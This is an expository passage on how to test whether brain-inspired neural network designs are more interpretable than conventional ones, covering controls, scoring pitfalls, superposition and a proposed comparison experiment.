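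Correcting for the number of tests solves that problem but not a more stubborn one, which is that a random network can preserve real information from its input. The researchers behind *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore compared BERT, an early language model, with 100 copies that had random weights. They calculated the probability of the result under random computation as:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

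If 4 of the 100 copies match the trained network, p is 5 / 101, or just under 0.05. With only 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1 / 21, or about 0.048, so a small number of controls can be enough for a basic test.

| What the probe reads | Against a simple baseline | Against random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | Every layer of BERT does much better than guessing | No layer is statistically distinguishable |
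| Parts of speech | Accuracy is highest in the middle layers | Only the middle layers do better |
| Locations of places on a map, in a different model | Even the input layer does much better than guessing | The last layers do better |

The surprising result on film reviews doesn't mean that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, since its later layers increasingly outperformed the random copies. In the map experiment, the trained model's word representations explained about 45% of the variation in location before any further processing. The researchers kept these representations when they randomised the rest of the model, and passing them through the random layers lowered the figure only to about 38%. A probe on the last layer would therefore seem to reveal a map of the world even if the layers had only passed the words along imperfectly.

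In one of the random transformers that Heap and colleagues tested, a feature was active on the letters "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". It was automatically described as representing people or entities with authority over something. Most features in these random transformers seem to respond to one word or a few, which makes them easy to predict but doesn't show that the network computed anything.

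In another control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word with new random numbers every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. The automatic score can therefore detect consistent responses to words, but it often doesn't show whether a network learned them.

To separate trained from random networks, the study used entropy to measure how widely a feature's activity was spread over different words. A feature active on only one word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of trained networks but stayed lower in random ones. Some features in trained networks had both high entropy and accurate descriptions, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas.

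The automatic score separated trained and random networks better in the smallest transformers than in the largest, and earlier work had found that it separated them well in a one-layer transformer. Researchers therefore can't apply a random-network control measured in one network to another of a different size or design.

### Random parts in the measuring tool

A sparse autoencoder is also a trained network, so its training needs a control too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a trained language model but restricted parts of the autoencoder to random or nearly random values. In the most successful version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting direction.

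This autoencoder scored 0.87 for the accuracy of its descriptions, against 0.90 for an unrestricted one. In the causal editing test, researchers change some of the features for "Paris" to those for another city, such as Tokyo. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. This autoencoder scored 0.73 on that test, against 0.72 for the unrestricted one, so an intervention score can be high even when the features are largely random.

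But these features were only partly random, because the rule let training move them to a cosine similarity as low as 0.8 with their starting directions. At that limit, 64% (0.8²) of a feature's squared length lies along the random direction, and training determines the other 36%. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the share of the model's activity that the autoencoder explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. So training the directions helped, but a good score alone is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's real features.

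They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones the autoencoders found. On the more realistic version of these data, three of the four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variation but found only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth type found 43% of the features.

### When the test gives away the answer

A score can also be high because the test is too easy to pass without the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found this in a test that shows a language model some text with marked words and asks whether they fit a feature's description. The score is balanced accuracy:

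Balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of true examples accepted + share of false examples rejected)

The test used 17-token passages, and the software had centred most of the true examples on the token where the feature responded most strongly. A control rule could therefore ignore the description and answer "yes" whenever the middle (ninth) token was marked. Across 500 features from GPT-2, this rule scored 0.979, while the language models that read the descriptions scored 0.838, 0.141 lower.

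The test could not show how much the descriptions contributed, so the negative result does not mean that they were bad or that the language models relied on the rule. In the few cases where the rule gave the wrong answer, the models rarely gave the same answer. Chen had to reconstruct which words the software had marked, and the rule's score fell to 0.880 under a more cautious assumption.

A better version used ordinary passages cut at random points. On these passages, one model's predictions correlated at 0.331 with the features' actual activity when it had the right descriptions, and at 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions among the features. Correlation and balanced accuracy are on different scales, but 0.331 is much better evidence than 0.838 because its control is near zero.

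The shortcut would also favour some architectures over others. Suppose a unit is active only on the central token of each passage. The correlation between its activity and a rule that always predicts 1 in the centre and 0 elsewhere is:

r = √[(1 − π) / (1 − π + κ²)]

Here π is the share of tokens that are central, which is 1/17, and κ is the standard deviation of the peaks divided by their average height. If κ is 0.3, the correlation is about 0.96. The same rule averaged 0.732 on the GPT-2 features, whose activity was less concentrated. A network whose neurons are active only briefly could therefore score almost perfectly even if no one has understood it.

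*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) examines how scores also change with less obvious choices, such as the collection of texts, the random choice of examples, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of those descriptions. Together, such choices affected the scores more than the type of autoencoder did. If two groups each score their own network with their own software, the difference between their results may come more from the software than from the networks.

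### Neurons, synapses and learned features

All these scores depend on what counts as a unit. For example, if a network has two neurons, and a picture of a cat produces the activities (1, 0) while a picture of a car produces (0, 1), each neuron has a selectivity of 1. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same activities become (0.71, −0.71) for the cat and (0.71, 0.71) for the car. The first new unit responds equally to both, so its selectivity is 0, although no information has been lost. A linear probe would do equally well before and after the rotation, so we can't use its accuracy to judge whether single neurons are readable.

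A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activity before it would change what the network computes. But in many transformers, researchers could rotate the running total that the layers read from and add to, adjust the surrounding weights to compensate, and get the same answers. The individual numbers in that total therefore have no special status, and scoring them against the neurons of a worm-inspired controller would make the transformer look less interpretable than it is. It would be fairer to score the neurons in the transformer's ordinary layers.

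Rotation can also serve as a control. Bau and colleagues found that randomly rotating an image network's activity sharply reduced the number of units that matched a labelled concept, even though the rotation preserved the information. The size of this drop measures how closely the labelled concepts align with individual neurons. Researchers could compare the drop in a brain-inspired network with the drop in a conventional one to test the claim that brain-like design gives neurons clearer roles.

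Synapses, neurons and learned features are not interchangeable when comparing interpretability scores across architectures. A neuron is part of the network, while a sparse autoencoder's features have to be learned by a second network. In Dragon Hatchling, a synapse can be selective even when neither of the neurons it connects is. Comparing the best synapse in one model with a typical neuron in another would therefore confuse the effect of the architecture with the effect of which units were chosen.

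Searching more features can also inflate a score. For one of their tests, Korznikov and colleagues picked the single feature that best identified a concept from a set of 73,728. At one setting, trained features and features with completely random directions both reached an accuracy of 0.70. In a set that large, some features will match almost any concept by chance. Researchers should therefore score the same kind of unit in each network, draw the units at random, and search equally large sets if they report the best examples.

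The table lists the control that each score needs and the kinds of network it suits.

| Score | Necessary control | Recurrent networks | Spiking networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity index | Shuffled class labels | Only if activity is never negative | Yes, using spike counts over a fixed period | Only for neurons that never output negative values |
| Overlap with labelled concepts | Random rotation and an untrained network | Only if units correspond to places in an image | Only if units correspond to places in an image | Image models only |
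| Success at predicting a unit's response | Predictions without the description or with a shuffled one, and an untrained network | Yes, if every test includes the same amount of earlier input | Yes, using spike counts over a fixed period | Yes |
| Probe accuracy | Random-label task and an untrained network | Yes, with equally many inputs to each probe | Yes, but the result depends on the period chosen | Yes, with equally many inputs to each probe |
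| Faithfulness under intervention | Random sets of units of the same size | Yes, if the intervention covers the same steps | Yes, but changing the number of spikes and changing their timing are separate tests | Yes |

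## Why might a result from a small network and a simple task fail in a larger one?

A small network on a simple task can be easy to interpret for reasons that no longer hold when both grow. A richer task may involve more features than the network has neurons, and researchers may no longer know which features to look for. But larger networks are not always harder to interpret, and some methods that were first used on a handful of neurons now work on models with billions of parameters. Researchers have mostly tested larger brain-inspired language models for performance and similarity to brains, so it is still unclear whether these models are as easy to interpret as the small networks.

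### More features than neurons

The pendulum task for the worm-inspired controllers has only two variables, and Wang and colleagues scored four cells in each network, so each variable could have its own neuron. A language model has to represent currencies, steam engines, quotation marks and many other concepts, probably more than it has neurons. It can do this through superposition, which Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) describe in *The Expert Strikes Back* as storing concepts in directions that are nearly at right angles to one another.

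Suppose a network has m neurons, and each feature has a random direction of length 1. To read how active feature i is, an analyst multiplies the network's activity by that feature's direction, neuron by neuron, and adds up the results:

Reading of feature i = aᵢ + Σ aⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ)

Here aᵢ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not, dᵢ is its direction, and the sum runs over all the other features. That sum is interference. It would be zero if all the directions were exactly at right angles, but m neurons have room for only m such directions. For two random directions, dᵢ · dⱼ averages 0 and has a standard deviation of about 1/√m. If k features are active, their contributions partly cancel, and the interference has a standard deviation of about

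√k × 1/√m = √(k/m)

With 5 active features and 100 neurons, the interference is √0.05, or about 0.22. An active feature reads about 1 ± 0.22 and an inactive one about 0 ± 0.22, so a threshold of 0.5 would mistake an inactive feature for an active one about 1.3% of the time. With 1,000 neurons, the interference falls to 0.07 and such errors almost never happen.

The formula does not include the total number of stored features. A network with 1,000 neurons could store 10,000 features and still tell them apart, as long as only about 5 were active at once. This suits language, because any one sentence involves very few of the features a model stores.

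Superposition makes single neurons much harder to read. A random direction spreads over all the neurons, so in a network of 100, a typical feature adds or subtracts about 0.1 at each. Every neuron therefore responds a little to every feature, though the features can still be distinguished from the activity of the whole network. Training can find better directions than random ones, so the formula is only a rough guide.

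How mixed neurons become depends on how many features the task requires per neuron. Adding neurons lowers that ratio, and a richer task raises it. Scaling up usually involves both changes, so we can't tell from size alone whether neurons will become more mixed.

### Why neurons might keep to one variable anyway

In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue that nonnegative firing rates and the energy that firing uses both work against mixing in real neurons.

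For example, suppose two independent variables are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and energy is measured as average squared activity. If each of two neurons carries one variable, their total energy is 0.67. The neurons could instead carry the sum and the difference of the variables, scaled to preserve the same information. Because the difference is sometimes negative and activity cannot be, the second neuron needs a constant added to its activity, which raises the total energy to 1.17. If negative activity were possible, the two arrangements could use the same energy.

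This is a good reason to expect cleaner neurons in some brain-like networks, but it assumes that there are enough neurons for each variable to have its own. The effect also appears only when the task presents the variables in a wide enough range of combinations. Whittington and Dorrell describe their thesis as far from substantiated, especially in areas such as vision, where nobody knows which algorithm the brain uses.

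Conventional networks can also have both properties, through ReLU neurons and penalties on activity or weights. Whittington and Dorrell guess that spiking and rules for changing synapses are among the biological details that matter least to the brain's algorithms. Designers of brain-inspired networks often borrow both.

They also discuss an experiment by Jarvis and colleagues in which a small change to the task led to a different algorithm. The task was XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, with a third input added that gives away the answer by either a wide or a narrow margin. With a wide margin, a small ReLU network learned to use the third input, with two neurons. With a narrow margin, it used a separate neuron for each of the four combinations of the original inputs. A correct explanation of one network would therefore be wrong for the other, even though both have the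 same architecture.

### Knowing what to look for

Wang and colleagues knew in advance that angle and velocity matter to a pendulum, but the five variables they listed for driving were already too few to describe every neuron.

Language has no agreed list of concepts to test for. Whittington and Dorrell point out that many of neuroscience's successes involve simple, well-defined algorithms, such as path integration, in which an animal tracks its position by adding up its movements. Vision and language have no comparably precise description, so researchers test the concepts for which they have labels. Herbst and colleagues used 58 such concepts, covering parts of speech, computer code, the typesetting language LaTeX and ordinary text.

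Such a test can miss mixed neurons. Suppose a neuron responds to two unrelated concepts out of 10,000, and a researcher tests 58 chosen at random. If one of the neuron's concepts is among them, the other has only a 57 in 9,999 chance of being included, or about 0.6%, so the neuron would almost always look as if it had a single meaning. In the pendulum task, which has two variables, the same test would always reveal the mixture.

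### Reading time

The 19-neuron driving controller has 253 synapses, and an analyst who spent one minute on each could look at them all in a little over four hours. A network of 4,096 neurons, as many as in the Continuous Thought Machine for photographs, could have up to 4,096², or about 16.8 million, connections. Looking at all of those at the same speed would take about 140 years of full-time work.

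If only one connection in a thousand were present, as in OpenAI's sparsest transformers, reading the connections would take about seven weeks. But as a network grows, checking how neurons work together gets harder much faster than reading connections does. The 19 neurons form 524,288 possible groups, and a computer could simulate switching off each group in turn. For 4,096 neurons, the number of possible groups has more than 1,200 digits.

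Researchers can save time by having AI tools write the descriptions or by interpreting larger units. Herbst and colleagues did both by having a language model label hundreds of experts in mixture-of-experts models. They found that many experts have narrow jobs, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. This may help explain why most of the broad families of experts that Salomone and colleagues tested did not behave like separate modules. But a label for a whole expert does not explain how its neurons do the job, so it is less detailed than the explanations researchers have sought for worm-inspired controllers.

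### Thousands of explanations for six neurons

Even a network small enough to read completely may have more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. It had only 18 connections, so they could check every possible circuit.

They found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own. On average, they found 535.8 ways per circuit to interpret the neurons as logic gates that fitted the neurons' activity, or 45,543 in total. These explanations can conflict. For inputs A and B, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The outputs are always the same, but the intermediate steps are different.

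The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that could implement them. A match counted as perfect only if changing the neurons' activity always had the same effect as changing the corresponding step in the algorithm. This test is stricter because it involves intervention, but 159 matches passed it, including some for each algorithm.

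Méloux and colleagues then varied the size of the network and the number of logic gates it had to compute at once:

| Change | Explanations, starting from circuits | Explanations, starting from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers widened from 2 to 5 neurons | Median rose from 38 to 910,000 | Median rose from 8 to 3,700 |
| Gates increased from 1 to 4 | Fell | Fell |

The first row suggests that larger networks will have more competing explanations, and the second that richer tasks will leave fewer. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger when both the network and the task grow. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network with two layers of 128 neurons to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But those layers had only three neurons each, so this is weak evidence about large layers. They acknowledge that language models may not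 have the same problem, but argue that someone would need to show why it disappears.

Having several explanations that fit a network may be acceptable if the only aim is to predict or control it on the task it has learned. It becomes a problem when researchers apply one of them to a harder task. Apart from noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, so explanations that agree on all four can still disagree on anything new. Many of the pronoun circuits Drori found failed in this way.

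### Does interpretability fall as networks grow?

Direct evidence is limited, and most of it concerns conventional networks. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues tested people's understanding of units in vision models and found that neither larger models nor larger training sets made the units easier to understand. They also found no steady decline with size, though their result is now mainly of historical interest. Neurons in large language models have since received much better ratings than those in a small one did in 2023, but the tools also improved, so the difference can't be attributed to size alone.

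In 2026, Herbst and colleagues made a more careful comparison of 12 language models. Some were mixture-of-experts models and others were dense, meaning that every token passes through all the neurons. For each of 58 concepts, they trained probes limited to between 1 and 64 neurons. If a single neuron works nearly as well as 64, the concept has something close to its own neuron. This was often true in the mixture-of-experts models and much less often in the dense ones.

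In one comparison, OLMoE-1B-7B did better than the dense OLMo-7B. Both have about 7 billion parameters, so total parameter count cannot explain the difference, but OLMoE uses only about 1 billion for any one token. Neurons also tended to be cleaner in models that use a smaller share of their experts at a time. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%, scored higher than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25%, though the two differ in many other ways.

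The size of the advantage is less certain, because each expert's probe saw only the tokens that the router had sent to that expert. The router had already done some of the sorting, as the researchers acknowledge. This could also affect the score, called F1, which combines the share of flagged tokens that are correct with the share of correct tokens that are flagged. For a probe that always answers "yes", it is:

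F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

Here p is the share of tokens that contain the concept. The researchers started with p = 0.5, for which this probe scores 0.67. If an expert for LaTeX receives mostly LaTeX, p could rise to 0.9, and the same useless probe would score 0.95. Picking the best expert for each concept would favour such cases, so some of the advantage may come from this effect unless the researchers rebalanced the tokens after routing.

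### Larger brain-inspired language models

AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, built modular models called MiCRo from existing language models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters. Each layer has four experts, named after brain networks for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge, and a router sends each token to one of them. The researchers first taught this division with 3,055 examples in which GPT-4o had assigned each phrase to an expert. They then trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples, and the division largely remained.

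Several tests support the experts' labels. On 1,000 short sentences, the router's preference for the social expert correlated at 0.7 with people's ratings of how much the sentences concerned mental states. Removing the logic expert sharply lowered scores in mathematics, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. But the labels describe only a choice among four options, which is at most two bits per token in each layer. Each expert is an ordinary transformer block, and knowing that the logic expert handled a token does not explain what the expert computed.

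AlKhamissi and colleagues also trained two baselines on the same data as MiCRo, one dense and one with modules but no assigned roles. They compared the performance and human-like behaviour of all three designs, but in the main study they tested only MiCRo for routing and specialisation. The modular baseline could have developed clear roles without being assigned them, as ordinary language models sometimes do.

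At 3 billion parameters, MiCRo scored higher than the modular baseline and lower than the dense one on two tests. It got 57.2% of school mathematics problems right, compared with 51.6% for the modular baseline and 58.0% for the dense one. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 45.4%, compared with 45.2% and 48.6% respectively.

The study also includes a result that did not carry over to larger models. In another version of MiCRo, the experts share the attention part of each layer, as in a standard mixture-of-experts model. This version developed the intended specialists at 1 billion parameters but not at 3 billion. In a second family of models, it specialised partly at 135 million and 360 million parameters and failed at 1.7 billion. Testing only the 1-billion-parameter model would not have revealed the problem. Giving each expert its own attention solved the problem at 3 billion parameters,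 but AlKhamissi and colleagues have not shown that this works in larger models.

Other researchers arrange a network's units on a map, so that units with similar activity sit close together. *Topoformer* (2025) presents this kind of layout as one reason that brains are easier to interpret at first sight than deep networks. In 2024, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, in *TopoLM*, trained a model about the size of GPT-2 small with an extra penalty in each layer:

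Spatial loss = ½ · [1 − corr(r, d)]

For every pair of nearby units, r measures how similar their activity is, and d is one divided by the distance between them. The loss is 0 when closeness and similarity match perfectly. The researchers also trained a baseline with the same settings but no spatial penalty.

Moran's I measures clustering on a scale from −1 to 1 and is high when neighbouring units have similar preferences. For nouns and verbs, it was 0.48 in TopoLM and 0.11 in the baseline. Blurring the activity to imitate a brain scan raised these figures to 0.81 and 0.60, so most of the baseline's clustering after blurring came from the blur.

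Clustering describes where units are, and units can be clustered without having clear preferences. Rathi and colleagues measured clustering of 0.66 in a version of Topoformer, but only about 11% of its units responded significantly differently to nouns and verbs. Conversely, randomly reassigning the positions of TopoLM's units would destroy the clustering without changing what any unit does.

A map could still save time if an analyst could read one unit and safely assume that its neighbours do much the same. *TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Murty, 2025) provides some indirect support. In language models with about 125 million parameters, a stronger spatial penalty made activity vary along fewer dimensions. The mapped layers could also shrink by 80% with little loss of performance, especially when the penalty was strong. But this redundancy could make ablation less informative, as with the duplicate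 neurons in the worm-inspired controllers. Deb and colleagues conclude that such maps can make AI models more interpretable, but they report no interpretability score in their main results.

Liquid AI, a company founded by several of the researchers behind liquid networks, has built much larger models. Their architecture is quite different from that of the early networks. In a typical liquid cell, which *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks* (2024) illustrates, three small networks process the same signal, and one acts as a time constant that controls how the cell mixes the outputs of the other two. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes models with 350 million to 8.3 billion parameters that mainly use this operation instead:

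Output = Linear[ C · Conv₃(B · h) ]

B, C and h come from the current representation of each token. Conv₃ combines the values of three neighbouring tokens, and B and C are gates that strengthen or weaken the signal before and after this step. The operation has no time constant and no state that changes according to a differential equation. In the 1.2-billion-parameter version, 10 of the 16 layers use this operation and the other 6 use attention.

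Liquid AI included liquid cells among the options in an automated search for LFM2's architecture. Gated convolutions with a few attention layers repeatedly scored best on answer quality, speed and memory use on phones and laptops. Interpretability was not one of the criteria, so the result does not show that liquid cells are hard to interpret. LFM2's performance also can't support claims about how interpretable liquid cells are, because LFM2 does not use them.

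| Model | Performance | Likeness to brains or human behaviour | Interpretability of a matched baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRo | Mixed results against two baselines trained on the same data | Closer to human behaviour than both baselines at 1 billion parameters | No score in the main study |
| TopoLM | 0.71 against 0.76 on grammar, 0.68 against 0.65 on other language tasks | More clustering, but slightly worse at predicting brain activity (0.78 against 0.80) | Clustering only |
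| TopoNets (language) | About equal to the baseline or slightly lower | Clusters of units that respond to similar lengths of text | No score in the main results |
| LFM2 | Up to twice as fast as similarly sized models, with similar or better quality | Not a design criterion | Not a design criterion |

### Is the task to blame?

One objection to looking for an interpretable architecture is that networks are hard to interpret mainly because of their task and data. A network that predicts ordinary text well must contain some trace of most things that people write about, however its neurons are wired, so a full account of it would be very long even if every neuron had a single meaning. According to this argument, pendulum controllers are easy to interpret because pendulums are simple, and a brain-inspired language model would be about as hard to understand as any other.

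The XOR experiments support part of this argument, because changing only the task altered both the neurons' roles and the number of valid explanations. The task largely determines how much there is to explain, but architecture still affects how tangled the computation is when the task stays the same, as it did in OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers and the image network that Cammarata studied.

If this is right, a pendulum task is a poor test of whether a design makes networks easier to interpret. When every network has enough neurons for the few variables involved, features may have little need to share neurons, whatever the design. A brain-inspired network could then have an advantage that appears only on richer tasks, or it could look readable on the pendulum and become harder to read once features have to share neurons.

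### Toy failures and toy successes

The Transmitter's *Not playing around*, an opinion article about neuroscience, defends models with only a few neurons. It mainly argues that if a method fails on a network that researchers fully understand, there is little reason to expect it to succeed on a much larger one. In its best example, researchers used a network with a single hidden neuron to show that silencing one neuron or connection at a time can mislead researchers about how a network works. They developed a method that silences combinations of them instead, and later applied it to a model with 56 billion parameters.

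This is good evidence that methods that work on tiny networks can also work on very large ones. But the claims about brain-inspired designs are that the networks themselves are easier to interpret. Applying a method to a network with 56 billion parameters does not make that network as easy to understand as one with a single hidden neuron.

Failures on toy tasks are usually more informative than successes. Suppose a method that works on large networks would pass a toy test 95% of the time, and a method that doesn't would pass 70% because the test is easy. If both kinds of method are equally common, a pass raises the chance that a method works on large networks from 50% to only 58%, while a failure lowers it to 14%. These numbers are invented, but any test that is easy to pass has a similar effect.

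This reasoning fails when something works only at scale. The Transmitter concedes that some phenomena do not appear in the smallest networks, such as the progression from edges to shapes to objects in deep vision models. Two small Continuous Thought Machines gained nothing from moving their attention, although the larger one depended on it. In MiCRo, a test borrowed from neuroscience for finding units involved in social reasoning worked better in larger models. Superposition can also make a small network harder to interpret than a large one if both learn the same rich task.

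A positive result in a toy model is stronger evidence about larger networks when its cause is likely to be present in them too. Chaudhari and colleagues found earlier that sending each input to a smaller share of the experts reduces superposition in toy models. Large models can do the same, and the results of Herbst and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over, though perhaps less than their scores imply. By contrast, the pendulum controllers had four scored cells for two variables, and a network that learns from ordinary text is unlikely to have that many cells per variable.

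## What experiment would settle whether a brain-inspired design is more interpretable?

The best test would be to train a brain-inspired network and several conventional ones to perform equally well on the same rich task, then measure how accurately descriptions of randomly chosen neurons predict what those neurons do. Researchers would repeat this at several network sizes and over many training runs. Most of the necessary methods have been published, but nobody seems to have combined them to test a brain-inspired design. Dragon Hatchling would be a good first candidate, because its designers report that it performs about as well as transformers with the same number of parameters.

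### A precedent from 2022

Anthropic ran an early version of this experiment on ordinary transformers. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the function that the neurons apply to their inputs. The new function, SoLU, is:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and the largest numbers get most of the total. If four neurons have inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1, SoLU gives outputs of about 2, 0, 2 and 0. Strong activity suppresses weak activity, an effect neuroscientists call lateral inhibition. A feature with its own neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. The researchers hoped this would encourage networks to give each feature its own neuron.

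SoLU alone made the networks perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a standard rescaling step after it, called layer normalization, removed this penalty. At every size, the modified networks then performed like ordinary ones with 0.95 to 1.05 times as many parameters.

To compare interpretability, some of the authors rated 60 random neurons from each design at each of five network sizes, without knowing which design a neuron came from. For each neuron, they spent a minute or two looking at passages that strongly activated it, and passed it if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activity. In networks with up to 40 layers, about 60% of SoLU neurons passed, compared with about 35% of ordinary ones. In the largest networks, with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, 42% of SoLU neurons and 33% of ordinary ones passed.

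With 60 neurons per network, the 9-point gap at the largest size has a standard error of about 9 points. The true gap could be anything from zero to the 25 points found in smaller networks, so it isn't clear that SoLU's benefit declined.

Elhage and colleagues also trained a 16-layer network with the extra normalization but without SoLU. It scored about halfway between the two designs, so part of the benefit may have come from the normalization, which they had added only to restore performance.

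The researchers mainly warned that some features may have become hidden. Layer normalization can amplify weak activity, so features spread over many neurons could survive in a form that is easy to overlook. One neuron seemed to respond to "left" and "right", but after normalization its weak activity was much more often about something else. The researchers later added that they had become more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activity. A new experiment should therefore include weak activity and check how much of the network's computation the descriptions account for.

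### What to hold equal

Researchers can match networks on neurons, parameters, training compute or performance, but matching them on one usually makes them differ on another. For example, Dragon Hatchling's 24-million-parameter version has 32,768 neurons. In a transformer whose layers pass on 512 numbers per token, each neuron needs 512 incoming and 512 outgoing weights, so 32,768 neurons would need about 34 million parameters for these weights alone.

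| Held equal | Question it answers | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Is a typical neuron clearer when there are equally many to read? | Parameters, compute, performance |
| Parameters | Which design is clearer for a given amount of memory? | Neurons, compute, performance |
| Training compute | Which design is clearer for a given training budget? | Neurons, parameters, performance |
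| Performance | Which design is clearer among networks that do the task equally well? | Neurons, parameters, compute |

Wang and colleagues gave the worm-inspired controllers and their baselines the same number of cells, which is reasonable for testing how readable a small layer is. For the main comparison, it is better to match the networks on performance, because a network can be easier to interpret simply by doing less. Elhage and colleagues give the extreme example of replacing a neural network with a linear regression, which would be much easier to understand but would probably perform very poorly.

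Researchers can match performance by training each design at several sizes and comparing networks with the same prediction error. This also shows whether one design offers a better trade-off between interpretability and performance. Within a single design, making a network sparser can improve interpretability and worsen performance, as it did in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, so if only one network of each design is compared, the two may differ only in how they balance interpretability against performance.

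Two networks with the same average error can still have different skills. For example, the SoLU networks matched the ordinary ones overall but seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia. Researchers should test a range of abilities before deciding that two networks are equivalent.

### The baselines

The experiment needs a conventional transformer tuned as carefully as Dragon Hatchling, because tuning can greatly change a baseline's results. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained small networks to find an object in a simple grid world and tried three learning rates for each new baseline, in training runs excluded from the final comparison. One baseline's average success during training was 0.62 at the best rate and 0.12 at the worst.

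The next baseline is a transformer with equally sparse activity but no brain-inspired memory. In each layer, it would keep the most active 5% of neurons, about the share active in Dragon Hatchling, and set the rest to zero. *Sparse Transformer* uses this method but keeps only 8 of 8,192 neurons active per layer. It scores the neurons by having a language model describe 100 of them, chosen at random, and then use each description to predict which of 20 new passages activate the neuron.

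The sparse network scored 0.866, where guessing would give 0.5. A dense transformer with the same number of neurons scored 0.667, and another, which needed only 1,024 neurons per layer to reach a prediction error similar to the sparse network's, scored 0.605. Sparse activity alone can therefore produce a large advantage, which someone comparing Dragon Hatchling with an ordinary transformer could easily attribute to the synapses. However, all the networks used the same random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, and learned from simple children's stories. For designs based on sparse wiring, such as the worm-inspired controllers, the equivalent baseline would be a conventional network with most of its connections removed.

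A third baseline is Dragon Hatchling with its key feature, synaptic memory, replaced by ordinary attention and its sparse neurons left in place. Reveron-Fonseca's results show why this is worth doing. An LSTM beat a network without memory by 25 percentage points, but most of that lead seems to have come from counting the steps in each episode, which had a time limit. When a memoryless network of the same size received the time as an input, it came within 3.3 points of the LSTM. An LSTM with its memory erased at every step came within about 5 points of the intact one when it also received the time.

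Finally, each design needs untrained copies at every size. Heap and colleagues found that automatic interpretability scores rose with size even in networks with random weights, so raw scores could rise for reasons unrelated to learning. The main score should be the difference between the trained and untrained networks' scores.

### From random neurons to scores

The procedure could go as follows:

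1. Publish the hypotheses, the smallest difference that matters and the analysis code, and set aside test passages that nobody has used. Reveron-Fonseca decided in advance that a gap had to reach 15 points to support the main claims. The software opened a sealed set of 64 new maps only once, after the study had fixed its analysis.
2. Draw 100 neurons at random from each network. Zimmermann and colleagues drew a layer first and then a unit within it, which stops the largest layers from dominating. Report neurons that are never active separately, since they would otherwise disappear from the results.
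3. Have an AI model write a short description of each neuron from passages with strong, weak and no activity. Replace the activity values with ranks and remove anything else that could identify the design.
4. Give each description to another model, which sees pairs of new passages and picks the one that activates the neuron more. Half the pairs should involve strong activity and half weak activity. The score is the share of correct choices.
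5. Repeat step 4 with the descriptions shuffled among neurons, to find out how many choices the model gets right without the correct description.
6. Use the descriptions to predict the effects of changing the neurons' activity, then test these predictions on new passages from the same source and on a different kind of text.

It will be hard to hide the design from the describing model, because long runs of inactivity could reveal a sparse network. Researchers could ask the model to guess which design each neuron came from. If it is often right, they should distrust small differences in score. Human readers should also repeat the test on a random sample of neurons, in case the AI models find one design easier to describe for reasons that do not apply to people.

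Step 6 changes the kind of text because a description can fit its original source by accident. For example, a neuron that seems to respond to dates in news articles may respond to any four-digit number in computer code. To intervene, researchers could replace the neuron's activity with values guessed from the description, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues did with transformer neurons in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). Values from a useful description should preserve more of the network's performance than values from a shuffled one. Researchers who test a group of neurons also need to test a random group of the same size, the control that Rodrigues and Kang used for features of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

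To check for hidden features, researchers should describe every neuron in at least one layer, replace the whole layer's activity with the values the descriptions predict, and measure how much of the layer's contribution to performance remains. Suppose Dragon Hatchling's neurons score 0.90 on average but their descriptions preserve only 40% of the layer's contribution, while a transformer's neurons score 0.70 and their descriptions preserve 60%. Dragon Hatchling would then have clearer neurons but a less complete explanation, so calling it more interpretable would be misleading without specifying whether that meant clarity or completeness.

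The report should also show the full distribution of scores. An average of 0.75 could mean that every neuron is moderately predictable, or that half are perfectly predictable and the other half are no better than chance. An analyst could do much more with a network of the second kind, provided the predictable half includes the neurons that matter.

Individual scores may be much less reliable than the average. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measures this with the intraclass correlation:

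ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance between repeats)

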